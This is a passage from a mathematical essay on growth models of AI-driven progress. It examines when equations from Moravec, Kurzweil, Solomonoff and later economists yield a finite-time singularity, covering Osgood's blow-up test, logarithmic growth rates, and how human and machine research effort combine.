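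If each player in a chess game has ten possible moves at every turn, each extra move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions to evaluate by ten. Looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million.

Put into Moravec's model, the argument replaces the machine term V with log V:

dW/dt = 1 + log V

Since V = exp(W), log V is simply W, and the equation becomes dW/dt = 1 + W. Starting from W = 0, the solution is W = exp(t) - 1, so

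V = exp(exp(t) - 1)

This is a double exponential with no singularity. At t = 0.69, when Moravec's original version becomes infinite, V is only 2.72, and at t = 3 it is about 190 million. With a suitable choice of units, Kurzweil's fitted curve for twentieth-century computers has exactly this form. Kurzweil's double exponential therefore follows from the chess equation without using N.

The weak point is the Elo scale, which is already logarithmic. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) explains the relation. A player's expected score in a game is their playing strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, and an Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that strength. If a rating rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, then strength rises as a power of computation. For the chess programs, the power is 242/400, or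 about 0.6. Ten times the computation multiplies strength by 4, so the faster program should score about 80% against the slower one.

If knowledge grows like strength, the equation is dW/dt = 1 + V^0.6, and there is again a singularity, at t = (log 2)/0.6, or 1.16. Any other positive power a also gives a singularity, at t = (log 2)/a. A power of 0.1 delays it to t = 6.9, and a power of 0.01 to t = 69.

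Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that closely related measures of the same ability can respond very differently to computation. They also measure chess by the rate of winning against a fixed opponent. This rate can't exceed 100%, and against humans it has already reached that limit, since a budget smartphone can beat the world champion. The same chess results therefore lead to different futures in Moravec's model, depending on which measure knowledge resembles.

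| Measure of chess skill | Effect of ten times more computation | Corresponding equation | Growth of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | Adds 242 points | dW/dt = 1 + log V | Double exponential |
| Playing strength | Multiplies it by 4 | dW/dt = 1 + V^0.6 | Singularity at t = 1.16 |
| Score against a fixed opponent | Brings it closer to 100% | dW/dt = 1 + V^0.6/(1 + V^0.6) | Exponential, at most twice the humans-only rate |

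Chess results can't show which row is right. In Moravec's model, a unit of W is whatever multiplies computing power by 2.718, so choosing between the rows requires knowing how much sooner such improvements arrive when the researchers' computers are ten times faster. A chess rating list doesn't contain that information, because the programs on it don't design computers. The exponent also varies, even among board games. Neumann and Gros found 0.55 for programs they trained on Connect Four and Pentago, with progress flattening near perfect play, and they calculate about 1.3 from another researcher's results for Hex.

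Rescher's law, which Sandberg cites, fits the argument better because it describes science itself. It says that the total number of first-rate findings grows as the logarithm of total investment in research, while second-rate findings may grow in proportion to that investment. Unlike in the chess equation, the logarithm applies to the accumulated total, not the current rate. Let I be all research effort so far, from people and computers, so that dI/dt = 1 + V. If only first-rate findings improve computers, then W = log I and V = I. The loop gives dI/dt = 1 + I, a plain exponential, which is slower than Kurzweil's double exponential. If second-rate findings count equally, W is proportional to I, and the model again produces Moravec's singularity. The result therefore depends heavily on whether faster computers come from a few brilliant ideas or from many routine ones.

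Together, Kurzweil's two objections also imply growth much too slow for Moore's law. With V = W and dW/dt = 1 + log V, knowledge and computing power both grow only a little faster than linearly. To get a double exponential from the chess argument, he has to accept Moravec's V = exp(W), or something close to it. Moravec's reply that any positive power of V is enough for a singularity depends on the same assumption. If V = W^p and the machine term is V^a, dW/dt grows as W^(ap), and a singularity requires ap to be above 1. With the chess exponent of 0.6, V = W² still gives a singularity, but V = W^1.5 does not.

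## The boundary between very fast growth and a singularity

A rate of x^p gives a singularity for every p above 1, and a rate of x gives none. Some rates grow faster than x but more slowly than every higher power of x. In his 2003 note, Moravec looked among these rates for the boundary where singularities begin.

### Why the blow-up test works

For a rate equation dx/dt = f(x) with f positive, the blow-up test gives the time from a starting value x₀ to infinity as

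T = integral of dx/f(x), from x₀ to infinity

A singularity exists exactly when T is finite.

The proof calculates when x reaches each level, rather than how large x is at each date. Since f is positive, x rises and passes each level only once. At level x, it grows at rate f(x), so a small gain dx takes time dx/f(x). Adding up these times from x₀ to a level X gives the date t(X) when x reaches X.

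Every finite level X has a finite arrival date, because a continuous f has a smallest value between x₀ and X, and that value is above zero, so x can't stall on the way. Whether there is a singularity depends on how the arrival dates behave as X increases. If they all fall before some date T, x passes every finite level by then, which is a singularity. If they grow without limit, x is finite on every date, because there is always some level that it reaches only later.

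Mathematicians usually call this result Osgood's criterion. León, Peralta and Villa-Morales (2014), in *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation*, credit it to W. F. Osgood, who published it in 1898. Ichida's (2026) version, in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, also requires f to be smooth enough that each starting value has only one solution.

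Moravec's 2003 note begins with exponents a little above 1, which he writes as (n+1)/n. For dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1, the integral is exactly n. The solution is

x = (n/(n - t))^n

and the singularity comes at t = n. With n = 1 this is the familiar hyperbola. With n = 100 the exponent is 1.01 and the singularity is at t = 100. At t = 10 that curve has reached about 37,600, compared with 22,000 for the exponential. As n grows, the singularity recedes and (n/(n - t))^n approaches e^t.

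### Logarithmic growth rates

Moravec then tried the growth rate x(1 + log x). Since log x eventually falls below every positive power of x, this rate eventually falls below x^p for any p > 1. The formula includes the 1 because log x is zero at x = 1, so growth from that point would otherwise never start.

These equations become easy with the substitution y = log x. By the chain rule, dy/dt is dx/dt divided by x, which removes the factor x from the right-hand side. For dx/dt = x(1 + log x), this leaves

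dy/dt = 1 + y

so y = exp(t) - 1 and x = exp(exp(t) - 1), a double exponential with no singularity. The chess argument led to the same curve for computing power. If the logarithmic factor has a square, the equation for y is dy/dt = (1 + y)². This is the hyperbola's equation for 1 + y, so y = t/(1 - t), and x = exp(t/(1 - t)) has a singularity at t = 1.

Substituting log x for x makes the equation easier to solve without changing the answer, because log x becomes infinite exactly when x does.

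| dx/dt | dy/dt, with y = log x | x, starting from 1 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | exp(t) | None |
| x(1 + log x) | 1 + y | exp(exp(t) - 1) | None |
| x(1 + log x)^((n+1)/n) | (1 + y)^((n+1)/n) | exp((n/(n - t))^n - 1) | t = n |
| x(1 + (log x)²) | 1 + y² | exp(tan(t)) | t = π/2 |
| x(1 + log x)² | (1 + y)² | exp(t/(1 - t)) | t = 1 |
| x² | exp(y) | 1/(1 - t) | t = 1 |

The logarithmic factor therefore behaves just as x itself did. A power of 1 gives no singularity, and any higher power gives one.

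The logarithmic solutions in Moravec's 1999 note reach a singularity, unlike solutions with a logarithmic growth rate, such as x(1 + log x). In the last row, y is one of Moravec's solutions, log(1/(1 - t)).

The next step is to multiply by a logarithm of the logarithm. Let L(x) = 1 + log x. If dx/dt = x · L(x) · L(L(x)), then z = L(x) follows dz/dt = z · L(z), which is the equation just solved. Undoing the substitution gives x = exp(exp(exp(t) - 1) - 1), a triple exponential. Each further factor adds one more exponential, because the same substitution removes one factor and again gives a starting value of z = 1.

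| Rate | x at t = 0.5 | x at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| x · L(x) | 1.91 | 5.57 |
| x · L(x) · L(L(x)) | 2.49 | 97 |
| x · L(x) · L(L(x)) · L(L(L(x))) | 4.45 | 5 × 10^41 |

None of these four has a singularity. But raising the last factor in any of them to the power (n+1)/n creates a singularity at t = n, no matter how many logarithms come before it.

### Kurzweil's network argument

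Kurzweil had a reason for choosing a rate with a logarithm. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* proposes

dW/dt = W + W log W

where Kurzweil's appendix attributes the second term to a network effect. Suppose a network such as the internet has n users. If it doubles in size, each user finds it more valuable, but not twice as valuable. Kurzweil takes the value to each user to be proportional to log n, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to n log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had put the total at n², and Kurzweil considers this an overstatement.

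For knowledge, the two estimates have very different consequences. Kurzweil's rate is W(1 + log W), which gives a double exponential. A rate proportional to W² would give a singularity. (The solution printed in the appendix, exp(exp(t)), belongs to the equation without the first W. With it, the solution is exp(exp(t) - 1).)

Kurzweil doesn't explain why knowledge should grow at a rate proportional to the value of a network. Even if it does, n log n is hard to distinguish from a power of n slightly above 1. When a network grows from a million users to a billion, n log n rises about 1,500-fold, and so does n^1.059. Under dx/dt = x log x, x never reaches infinity in finite time, while under dx/dt = x^1.059, starting from x = 1, it does so at about t = 17. No one is likely to measure the value of a network precisely enough to determine which formula is correct.

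A slip by Kurzweil shows how much depends on the exact form. In his exchange with Moravec and Vinge, he wrote the rate as k^(1 + log k), which moves the factor 1 + log k into the exponent. With y = log k, the equation becomes

dy/dt = exp(y²)

The time from y = 0 to infinity is the integral of exp(-y²), which is half the area under the bell curve. Moravec showed that this version has a singularity at t = √π/2, or about 0.89, although Kurzweil was arguing against a singularity. The rate now grows faster than every power of k.

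### Moravec's infinite product

Moravec's note ends with a question. Since he could keep adding logarithmic factors without causing a singularity, he wondered what the limit of

x · L(x) · L(L(x)) · L(L(L(x))) · ...

might be. He imagined a function barely faster than linear, yet "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

The product is infinite for every x above 1. Applying L repeatedly brings a number down toward 1, but slowly. If a factor is 1 + e, with e small, the next factor is 1 + log(1 + e), or about 1 + e - e²/2. The excess over 1 therefore shrinks by only about e²/2 at each step, and after n steps it is close to 2/n. The product of the first n factors then grows roughly as n², so it has no finite limit.

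The solutions show the same failure. Each equation has a solution that is finite at every date, but at any fixed t above zero, adding enough factors makes x larger than any chosen number. At t = 0.1, counting x as the first factor, x is 1.2 with ten factors and about 1,060 with 22. With 23 factors, x has 461 digits.

The 1 that Moravec put inside each factor causes the trouble, because it keeps every factor above 1 forever. A better candidate uses plain logarithms and stops once the argument is small:

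F(x) = x for x between 1 and e, and F(x) = x · F(log x) for larger x

This makes F(x) equal to x · log x between e and e^e (about 15.2), and equal to x · log x · log log x from there to about 3.8 million. The number of factors is finite for any x, but it keeps increasing as x grows, so F outgrows every product of this form with a fixed number of logarithms.

This equation still has no singularity. Substituting y = log x gives dy/dt = F(y), which is the same equation, so x takes as long to go from e to e^e as from 1 to e, which is one unit of time. Kedlaya and Ng (2008), in *Solutions to the 69th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, use the same substitution to prove that the integral over every such stretch equals 1. There are infinitely many stretches, so x cannot become infinite in finite time. Starting from x = 1, x is 2.7 at t = 1, 15.2 at t = 2 and 3.8 million at t = 3. At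 t = 4 it has about 1.7 million digits.

With base-2 logarithms, the answer is different. Let F(x) = x between 1 and 2, and F(x) = x · F(log₂ x) above that. Since log₂ x is log x divided by log 2, the substitution now gives

dy/dt = F(y)/log 2

This is 1.44 times as fast as before, so each block takes log 2, or about 69%, of the time of the previous block. The block durations form a geometric series.

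| x | Date, natural logarithms | x | Date, base-2 logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.72 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 15.2 | 2 | 4 | 1.17 |
| 3.8 million | 3 | 16 | 1.51 |
| 1.7 million digits | 4 | 65,536 | 1.74 |
| Infinity | Never | Infinity | 2.26 |

The base of the logarithms in F determines whether there is a singularity, and the critical base is e. The singularity comes at about t = 147 with base 2.7 but never comes with base 2.72. Changing the base multiplies each logarithm by a constant. When the number of logarithmic factors is fixed, a change in units can absorb these constants, so the base has no effect on whether there is a singularity. But F gains factors as x grows, so the constants accumulate without limit. Jean-Charles (2009) posed the same problem for sums in *pushing Bertrand series* and remarked, incorrectly, that using base 2 "clearly does not affect the result".

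### The same problem with whole numbers

A problem from the 2002 Putnam competition, an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates, gives this result in whole numbers. As Scholes (2002), in *63rd Putnam 2002*, sets it out, f(1) = 1, f(2) = 2, and for larger n

f(n) = n · f(number of digits of n in base b)

The definition of f uses the number of digits in place of the logarithm. In base 2, for example, 3 has two digits, so f(3) = 3 · f(2) = 6, and 4 has three digits, so f(4) = 4 · f(3) = 24. The problem is to find the bases for which the sum 1/f(1) + 1/f(2) + 1/f(3) + ... is finite. If the nth improvement to a machine takes a time 1/f(n), infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time exactly when this sum is finite.

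The sum is finite only in base 2. Kedlaya and Ng (2002), in *Solutions to the 63rd William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, prove this by grouping numbers that have the same number of digits. The numbers with d digits share the factor f(d), and their reciprocals 1/n add up to a little more than log b. If the whole sum were a finite number S, then in base 3 or above S would have to be larger than S · log b. In those bases log b is at least log 3, which is about 1.1, so S would be larger than itself, which is impossible.

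In base 2 the corresponding factor is close to log 2 and stays below 1, so the sum is finite. Kedlaya and Ng place it between 2.079 and 2.185. The first 100,000 terms add up to 1.906, so about a tenth of the total time is left after 100,000 improvements.

The base-2 product has a practical use that depends on its finite sum. *Integer Distributions* describes how Rissanen, in 1983, turned 1/(n · log₂ n · log₂ log₂ n · ...) into a probability distribution over the whole numbers, and gives 2.865 as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. No such constant exists with natural logarithms, because the sum is then infinite.

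### No function lies exactly on the boundary

Some rates are faster than F and still have no singularity, so F is not the function right at the edge that Moravec was looking for. For any rate f without a singularity, let t(x) be the date at which growth reaches level x. Multiplying f by 1 + t(x), which grows without limit, changes the arrival date to log(1 + t(x)). This also grows without limit, so there is still no singularity. Multiplying f by (1 + t(x))² instead changes the arrival date to 1 - 1/(1 + t(x)), which approaches 1 as x grows, so there is a singularity at t = 1.

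Moravec's sequence follows this recipe. When the rate is x and growth starts from 1, the arrival date is log x, so the recipe gives the rate x(1 + log x). Applying the recipe again gives the rate for his triple exponential. Applied to F, it gives a rate even faster than F, but growth at that rate still never reaches infinity.

There is no slowest growth rate that produces a singularity, just as there is no fastest one that avoids it. Suppose f has a singularity, and let r(x) be the time left when x reaches a given level. Multiplying f by the square root of r(x) makes growth slower and slower relative to the original, but the total time is still finite, at 2 · sqrt(r(x₀)). A corresponding result holds for infinite sums. *Infinite Series* (Gnanapragasam, 2019) discusses Konrad Knopp's proof that no perfect test for convergence exists, which relies on a theorem of Abel and Dini.

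Ord's description of the threshold for a singularity therefore needs a small correction. He describes it as growing slightly faster than every function of the form A log A · log log A and so on, where A measures AI capability. F grows faster than all of these functions but has no singularity. Ord's description is a good rule of thumb, but the integral is the actual test.

### Mild and severe singularities

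Singularities also differ in how much of the growth happens near the end. Ord ranks growth rates from the mild A(log A)² to the severe e^A. Mild rates spread the growth over more of the available time, though their curves eventually rise above every hyperbola. Severe rates produce curves that lag behind every hyperbola until the singularity, when they too become infinite.

We can see this from how much of the total time remains when x reaches a given level. Each row starts from x = 1.

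| Rate | Time left at x = 10 | At x = 1,000 | At x = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^1.001 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| x(1 + log x)² | 30% | 13% | 6.7% |
| x² | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| x³ | 1% | 0.0001% | 10^-10 % |
| e^x | 0.01% | 10^-432 % | 10^-434,292 % |

Growth at the rate x(1 + log x)² and growth at the rate x² both reach a singularity at t = 1. At t = 0.9, x is about 8,100 under the first rate and 10 under the second, so a forecaster who knew only the date of the singularity could not predict x shortly before it.

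Ord's ranking places x^1.001 as more severe than x(1 + log x)², which looks wrong in the table. The ranking describes what happens as x goes to infinity, and x^1.001 has the smaller share of its time left before the singularity only after x passes about 10^3,960, far beyond any physically meaningful quantity. In Moravec's 1999 note, with computers alone, knowledge W grows at the rate e^W and computing power V at the rate V², so the same history looks severe when measured by W and ordinary when measured by V.

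### Why measured returns cannot settle the question

Economists often describe a rate by its local exponent, or elasticity, which is the percentage by which the rate rises when x rises by 1%. If the rate is x^p, the elasticity is p at every x, so one good measurement would be enough to tell whether there is a singularity. Ord points out that this depends entirely on assuming a power law. The blow-up test adds up the time taken to pass through every level of x up to infinity, and fast growth in one range can make up for slow growth in another.

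For example, suppose the speed is x² until x reaches a million, and a million times x after that. Growth looks explosive up to a million, where the local exponent is 2, but it is exponential from then on, so there is no singularity. If the speed is instead x up to a million and x² divided by a million above it, a process starting from x = 1 grows exponentially for 13.8 units of time, with no sign of explosive growth, and reaches a singularity one unit later.

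An exponent above 1 at every level does not guarantee a singularity either. If x grows at the rate x(1 + log x), the local exponent is 1 + 1/(1 + log x), which is 1.13 at x = 1,000 and 1.07 at a million. It always stays above 1 but approaches it too quickly for a singularity. Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for AI research could therefore fit a power law with a singularity or a double exponential without one. A singularity is guaranteed if the exponent stays above 1 by some fixed margin forever, but it can also occur when the exponent falls toward 1, as it does for the rate x(1 + log x)², whose exponent is 1 + 2/(1 + log x). Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion, and suggests also looking at how the exponent changes over time.

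The shape of the rate f also doesn't reliably indicate whether there will be a singularity. Ord notes that a rate can curve upward everywhere without causing a singularity, as x log x does, and can cause one without curving upward everywhere. Small wobbles in f usually don't affect whether a singularity occurs. The important exception is a rate that falls to zero at some level, since x can never pass that level, however fast growth would be above it.

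Outside support for research may change over time, as when funding is cut, and this can change the outcome. If dx/dt = a(t) · f(x), where a(t) is the outside support, then x reaches infinity in finite time only if the total of a(t) over time exceeds the integral of 1/f from the starting value of x to infinity. *On the Distribution of Explosion Time of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2013) gives this extension of the test. With f(x) = x² and x = 1 at the start, support that declines as exp(-t/2) delays the singularity from t = 1 to t = 1.39. Support that declines as exp(-2t) prevents it, and x levels off at 2.

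Random shocks are the other complication. *The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations* (2019) shows that the blow-up test still gives the right answer when the shocks have a constant size. But shocks proportional to x can prevent a singularity. León and colleagues add such shocks to a process that starts at x = 1 and grows at the rate x²/2. The singularity would come at t = 2 without the shocks, but with them the calculated probability that it never comes is 1/e, or 37%. An early run of negative shocks can reduce x so far that x² is too small to drive a recovery, and x then shrinks toward zero.

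### Whether the zone is realistic

Growth that is faster than exponential but has no finite-time singularity looks like a mathematical curiosity if the rate is kx^r and r could be any number. Economists already call exponential growth a knife-edge case because it requires r to be exactly 1, and no value of r produces the intermediate kind. Ord replies that the power law is itself an assumption. If there is some real chance that the rate has the form x log x, intermediate growth is no longer vanishingly unlikely.

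He also suggests how it could arise. If each of A AI researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers learn a little from one another's work, then total progress is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil's network argument uses the same arithmetic, with internet users in place of researchers. A logarithmic rate also follows, for different reasons, from the chess argument and from a model in which spending on computers rises as the logarithm of knowledge.

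Several separate mechanisms lead to the same rate, which makes growth in this zone more plausible. But all of them need a true logarithm, and their proponents have no evidence that rules out a small power. Ord accepts that the zone is narrow, since growth could easily leave it if research became harder or researchers duplicated one another's work.

The table shows how much a small error in the exponent matters in practice. It compares a logarithmic rate with two similar rates, each starting from x = 1.

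| Rate | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time to grow a millionfold | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.99 · (1 + log x) | 2.12 | 2.81 | Slower than exponential |
| x(1 + log x) | 2.07 | 2.70 | Double exponential |
| x^1.01 · (1 + log x) | 2.02 | 2.59 | Singularity at t = 4.08 |

The three cases have very different long-run outcomes, but the time they take to grow a millionfold differs by only about 4% from one row to the next. In the slowest case, the percentage growth rate keeps rising until x reaches about 10^43. Until then, anyone living through it would have no reason to call the growth slower than exponential.

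The exact zone is as fragile as its critics suggest, but growth that closely resembles it over any range people could observe is much easier to get. Ord considers the zone of little importance if growth is continuous, but takes it much more seriously if each round of improvement needs some minimum time.

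## How human and machine research effort combine

In dW/dt = 1 + V, Moravec adds the work of computers to the work of people. This makes the strong assumption that the two are what economists call perfect substitutes, so that a fixed amount of machine research can always replace an hour of human research, whatever the task. If research needs both people and machines, the singularity can come later or disappear, even with V = exp(W).

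### Solomonoff's research community

Solomonoff made the same assumption 14 years before Moravec. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. The people always count as 1, and at t = 0 there are no machines. The other variable, x, is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. Two equations link them:

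dc/dt = Rx and d(log x)/dt = Ac

A constant annual budget R buys more research machines each year as x, the amount of computing per dollar, rises. Computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the combined community of people and machines, with A as the constant of proportionality. R = 1 means one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff assumed that people alone double x every four years, so A = (log 2)/4, or 0.1733.

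The two equations reduce to one. The product Rx grows at the rate Ac · Rx, which equals Ac · dc/dt, and this is also the rate at which Ac²/2 grows. Rx and Ac²/2 therefore always rise by the same amount. They start at R and A/2, so

dc/dt = A(c² - 1)/2 + R

With no spending, c stays at 1 and ordinary Moore's law continues. With any positive R, the c² term produces a singularity.

| R | Solomonoff's date for the singularity | Exact date | Machines equal people | From then to the singularity |
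|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years | 0.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years | 5.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years | 15.1 years | 6.3 years |

Solomonoff's dates are about a tenth of a year too late, which makes no practical difference. Cutting the budget tenfold delays the singularity by only about ten years at the low end, because people working without help from machines make computing ten times cheaper in 13.3 years anyway.

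Writing M for the machines, so that c = 1 + M, makes the model easy to compare with Moravec's:

Solomonoff: dM/dt = A · M(1 + M/2) + R

Moravec: dM/dt = A · M(1 + M)

The M/2 appears because Solomonoff assumes that machines are bought from a constant budget. As x doubles faster, each doubling leaves less time to buy machines at the new price. With a small budget, the time from parity to the singularity is therefore 6.3 years, compared with one doubling time, or four years, in Moravec's model.

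### Solomonoff's milestones and his 11-year example

Solomonoff set the equations within a sequence of milestones.

| Milestone | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| A | Modern AI research begins | 1956, at a summer meeting at Dartmouth |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
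| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | Roughly human problem-solving ability in the machine's own fields | A few years after C and D |
| F | Machine capacity close to that of the computer science community | About ten years after E |
| G | Many times that capacity | Within 11 years in the example below |

He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about 100 million dollars by 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on gives R = 0.1, and the singularity follows about 11 years later, in 2036.

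Solomonoff expected growth by a factor of at least 100 rather than infinite growth. He wrote that infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". In his equation, c reaches 100 only about six weeks before the singularity. By then x has risen about 8,700-fold, which would have taken people alone 52 years. He considered the continued fall in computing costs the critical assumption. He thought new technologies then in sight could sustain it for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

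In an afterthought to the article, Solomonoff questioned whether human and machine effort can simply be added. Two scientists who work more or less independently do about twice the work of one, but they can exchange ideas only through the narrow channel of language. The parts of one large machine would have full access to one another, so he expected a machine with n times the capacity to do far more than n times the science. This would make the singularity come sooner. He also thought he might have underestimated hardware costs by a factor of 3 to 10, which would delay it.

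### Dividing research into tasks

Perfect substitution implausibly implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Modelers usually avoid this problem by dividing research into tasks. Machines can do a fraction f of the tasks, and only people can do the rest.

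The outcome depends on how the tasks combine. One possibility is a weighted product, in which each side's effort enters with an exponent equal to its share of the tasks. With human effort fixed at 1, this gives

dW/dt = V^f = exp(fW)

The time from V = 1 to infinity is the integral of exp(-fW) from W = 0, which is 1/f. The singularity therefore survives for every f above zero, though it comes after 2 time units if machines do half of the tasks and after 100 if they do 1%. (The full formula also has a constant between 1 and 2, depending on f, which would at most halve these times.)

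As with the chess exponent, this robustness depends on assuming V = exp(W). If V = W² instead, a singularity requires machines to do more than half of the tasks.

The other extreme is that every task is indispensable and the tasks must proceed in step. An unlimited supply of finished computer code is useless if nobody has decided what to test. People can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, which are a fraction 1 - f of the total, and so complete them 1/(1 - f) times as fast as before. Nothing can raise the pace further:

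dW/dt = 1/(1 - f) at most

If machines do half of the tasks, progress can at most double. If they do 90%, it can be at most ten times as fast, and at 99%, at most a hundred times. For any fixed machine share f below 1, W therefore grows linearly and V grows exponentially, with no singularity.

Before machines reach this limit, people can still help with the automatable tasks, so the total effort is 1 + V, as in Moravec's equation. Growth follows Moravec's curve until the machine share equals f, and then the growth rate stays constant. With f = 90% and a humans-only doubling time of two years, the two curves are identical until 3.6 months before Moravec's singularity, so measurements of growth before that point could not reveal the bottleneck. From then on, computing power doubles every 2.4 months indefinitely.

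Moravec noted that ideas take time to enter human minds. This delay hardly matters in his own equation, because the machine term doesn't depend on people catching up. But if somebody has to understand each result before the next step can begin, understanding becomes one of the indispensable tasks. Kurzweil's way around this limit is to merge human and machine intelligence, so that the human part of the loop speeds up too. In the task model, changing people in this way amounts to letting f reach 1.

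Solomonoff preferred to keep the delay. He wanted machines to explain each new technology in a form people could follow, and thought that if this proved impossible, "man would be foolish indeed to use it in any way". Such a rule would deliberately reserve a task for humans, even if machines could do all the research.

### The elasticity of substitution

Between these extremes lies a whole family of rules, which economists index by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, a research team that wants the most for its money raises the ratio of machine work to human work by about σ percent. With people's effort set to 1, the general rule is

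dW/dt = [f^(1/σ) · V^((σ-1)/σ) + (1 - f)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ-1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent on V is negative, so the machine term inside the brackets shrinks toward zero as V grows, leaving a ceiling of (1 - f)^(-1/(1-σ)).

| How the tasks combine | σ | dW/dt when V is very large | Singularity with f fixed below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | Infinite | Proportional to V | Yes |
| Good substitutes | Above 1 | Proportional to V | Yes |
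| Weighted product | 1 | Proportional to V^f | Yes |
| Complements | Between 0 and 1 | At most (1 - f)^(-1/(1-σ)) | No |
| Every task in step | 0 | At most 1/(1 - f) | No |

The ceiling rises steeply with σ. If machines do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 times the human pace at σ = 0, 100 times at σ = 0.5 and 10 billion times at σ = 0.9. The last case has no singularity, but people living through it would not notice the ceiling for a very long time. The dividing line at σ = 1 is mathematically exact, but in practice it matters much less than whether σ is near 0.5 or near 0.9.

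### Automation and bottlenecks in economics

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, brought this task model into the economics of AI. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has run since the Industrial Revolution, and combine this with the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors that improve quickly, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly tend to grow. In their model, σ is below 1, so growth depends on what is essential and hard to improve.

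They use "Type I explosion" for superexponential growth without a singularity and "Type II explosion" for growth with a finite-time singularity. The footnote on Type II cites Solomonoff's article.

If σ is below 1 and ideas get harder to find, automating one more batch of research tasks makes research more productive but doesn't raise the long-run growth rate. Faster long-run growth requires continuing automation. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers concentrates on an exponentially shrinking set of tasks, which produces steady exponential growth. In Moravec's model, where ideas don't get harder to find, the same assumption gives double-exponential growth. If 1 - f falls as exp(-θt) and every task is indispensable, then dW/dt = exp(θt), and V is finite at every date even though f approaches 1.

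Combining human and machine effort as a weighted product allows a Type II explosion while people still do part of the work. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and each new idea makes the next somewhat easier to find. Output becomes infinite in finite time if a 1% increase in ideas raises output by more than 0.5%. This example has two loops, since ideas raise output, and output pays for the machines that find more ideas.

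Full automation doesn't remove every bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues compare computing, where speeds rose about 10^11-fold after the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency has a thermodynamic limit. If both are essential, power plants eventually limit growth. They call Moore's law a possible cautionary tale because this improvement in computing did not make economies grow faster. This is a better argument against explosive economic growth than against Moravec's equation, which describes only computers.

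The economist Robin Hanson had already combined substitution and complementarity in one model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. A computer can replace the person in a given job, but jobs combine as a weighted product, so each job done well makes every other job more valuable. Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75% in four years if people's relative advantage differs only threefold between those points, computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year.

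In a variant where technology improves with experience, Hanson starts from an economy that doubles every 16 years. Reducing the exponent on human labor from 0.25 to 0.241, and raising the exponent on machines by the same amount, cuts the doubling time to little more than a year. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and growth accelerates without end. Economists who use a weighted product can therefore get dramatic results from small changes near this threshold.

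Recent work leans toward complements. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model with σ well below 1 to American data. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if existing machines and workers had improved as they actually did.

Their simulations depend heavily on the calibration. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last human tasks. As evidence that σ is below 1, Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labor. That estimate comes from the production of goods and services and may not hold for research. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*,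 gives an example of weak substitution in research: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

### When progress itself drives automation

The ceilings so far assume that f is fixed or follows a timetable. But better AI can also do more of the tasks. Suppose that, in Moravec's model, the human-only fraction falls as a power of computing power, 1 - f = V^(-μ), with μ at most 1. Even if every task is indispensable, the ceiling rises with V, and

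dW/dt = 1/(1 - f) = V^μ

This has the same form as the weighted product, and its singularity comes 1/μ time units after V = 1. With μ = 0.5, every fourfold increase in computing power halves the share of tasks that only humans can do. When V reaches a million, people still do 0.1% of the tasks, and the singularity is 0.002 time units away. The singularity occurs even though f stays below 1 until then, so a bottleneck prevents it only if the bottleneck shrinks too slowly.

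In October 2026, Tadepalli built this idea into a model of AI research and estimated its constants. The numbers of human researchers and of computer chips stay fixed, so all acceleration has to come from better software. AI technology, A, improves the loop in two ways. Capability is the fraction f of research tasks that AI can do, with 1 - f = A^(-μ). Efficiency is the research output per unit of computation on those tasks, and it grows as A^η. Progress follows

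dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1-β)

where R is total research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find.

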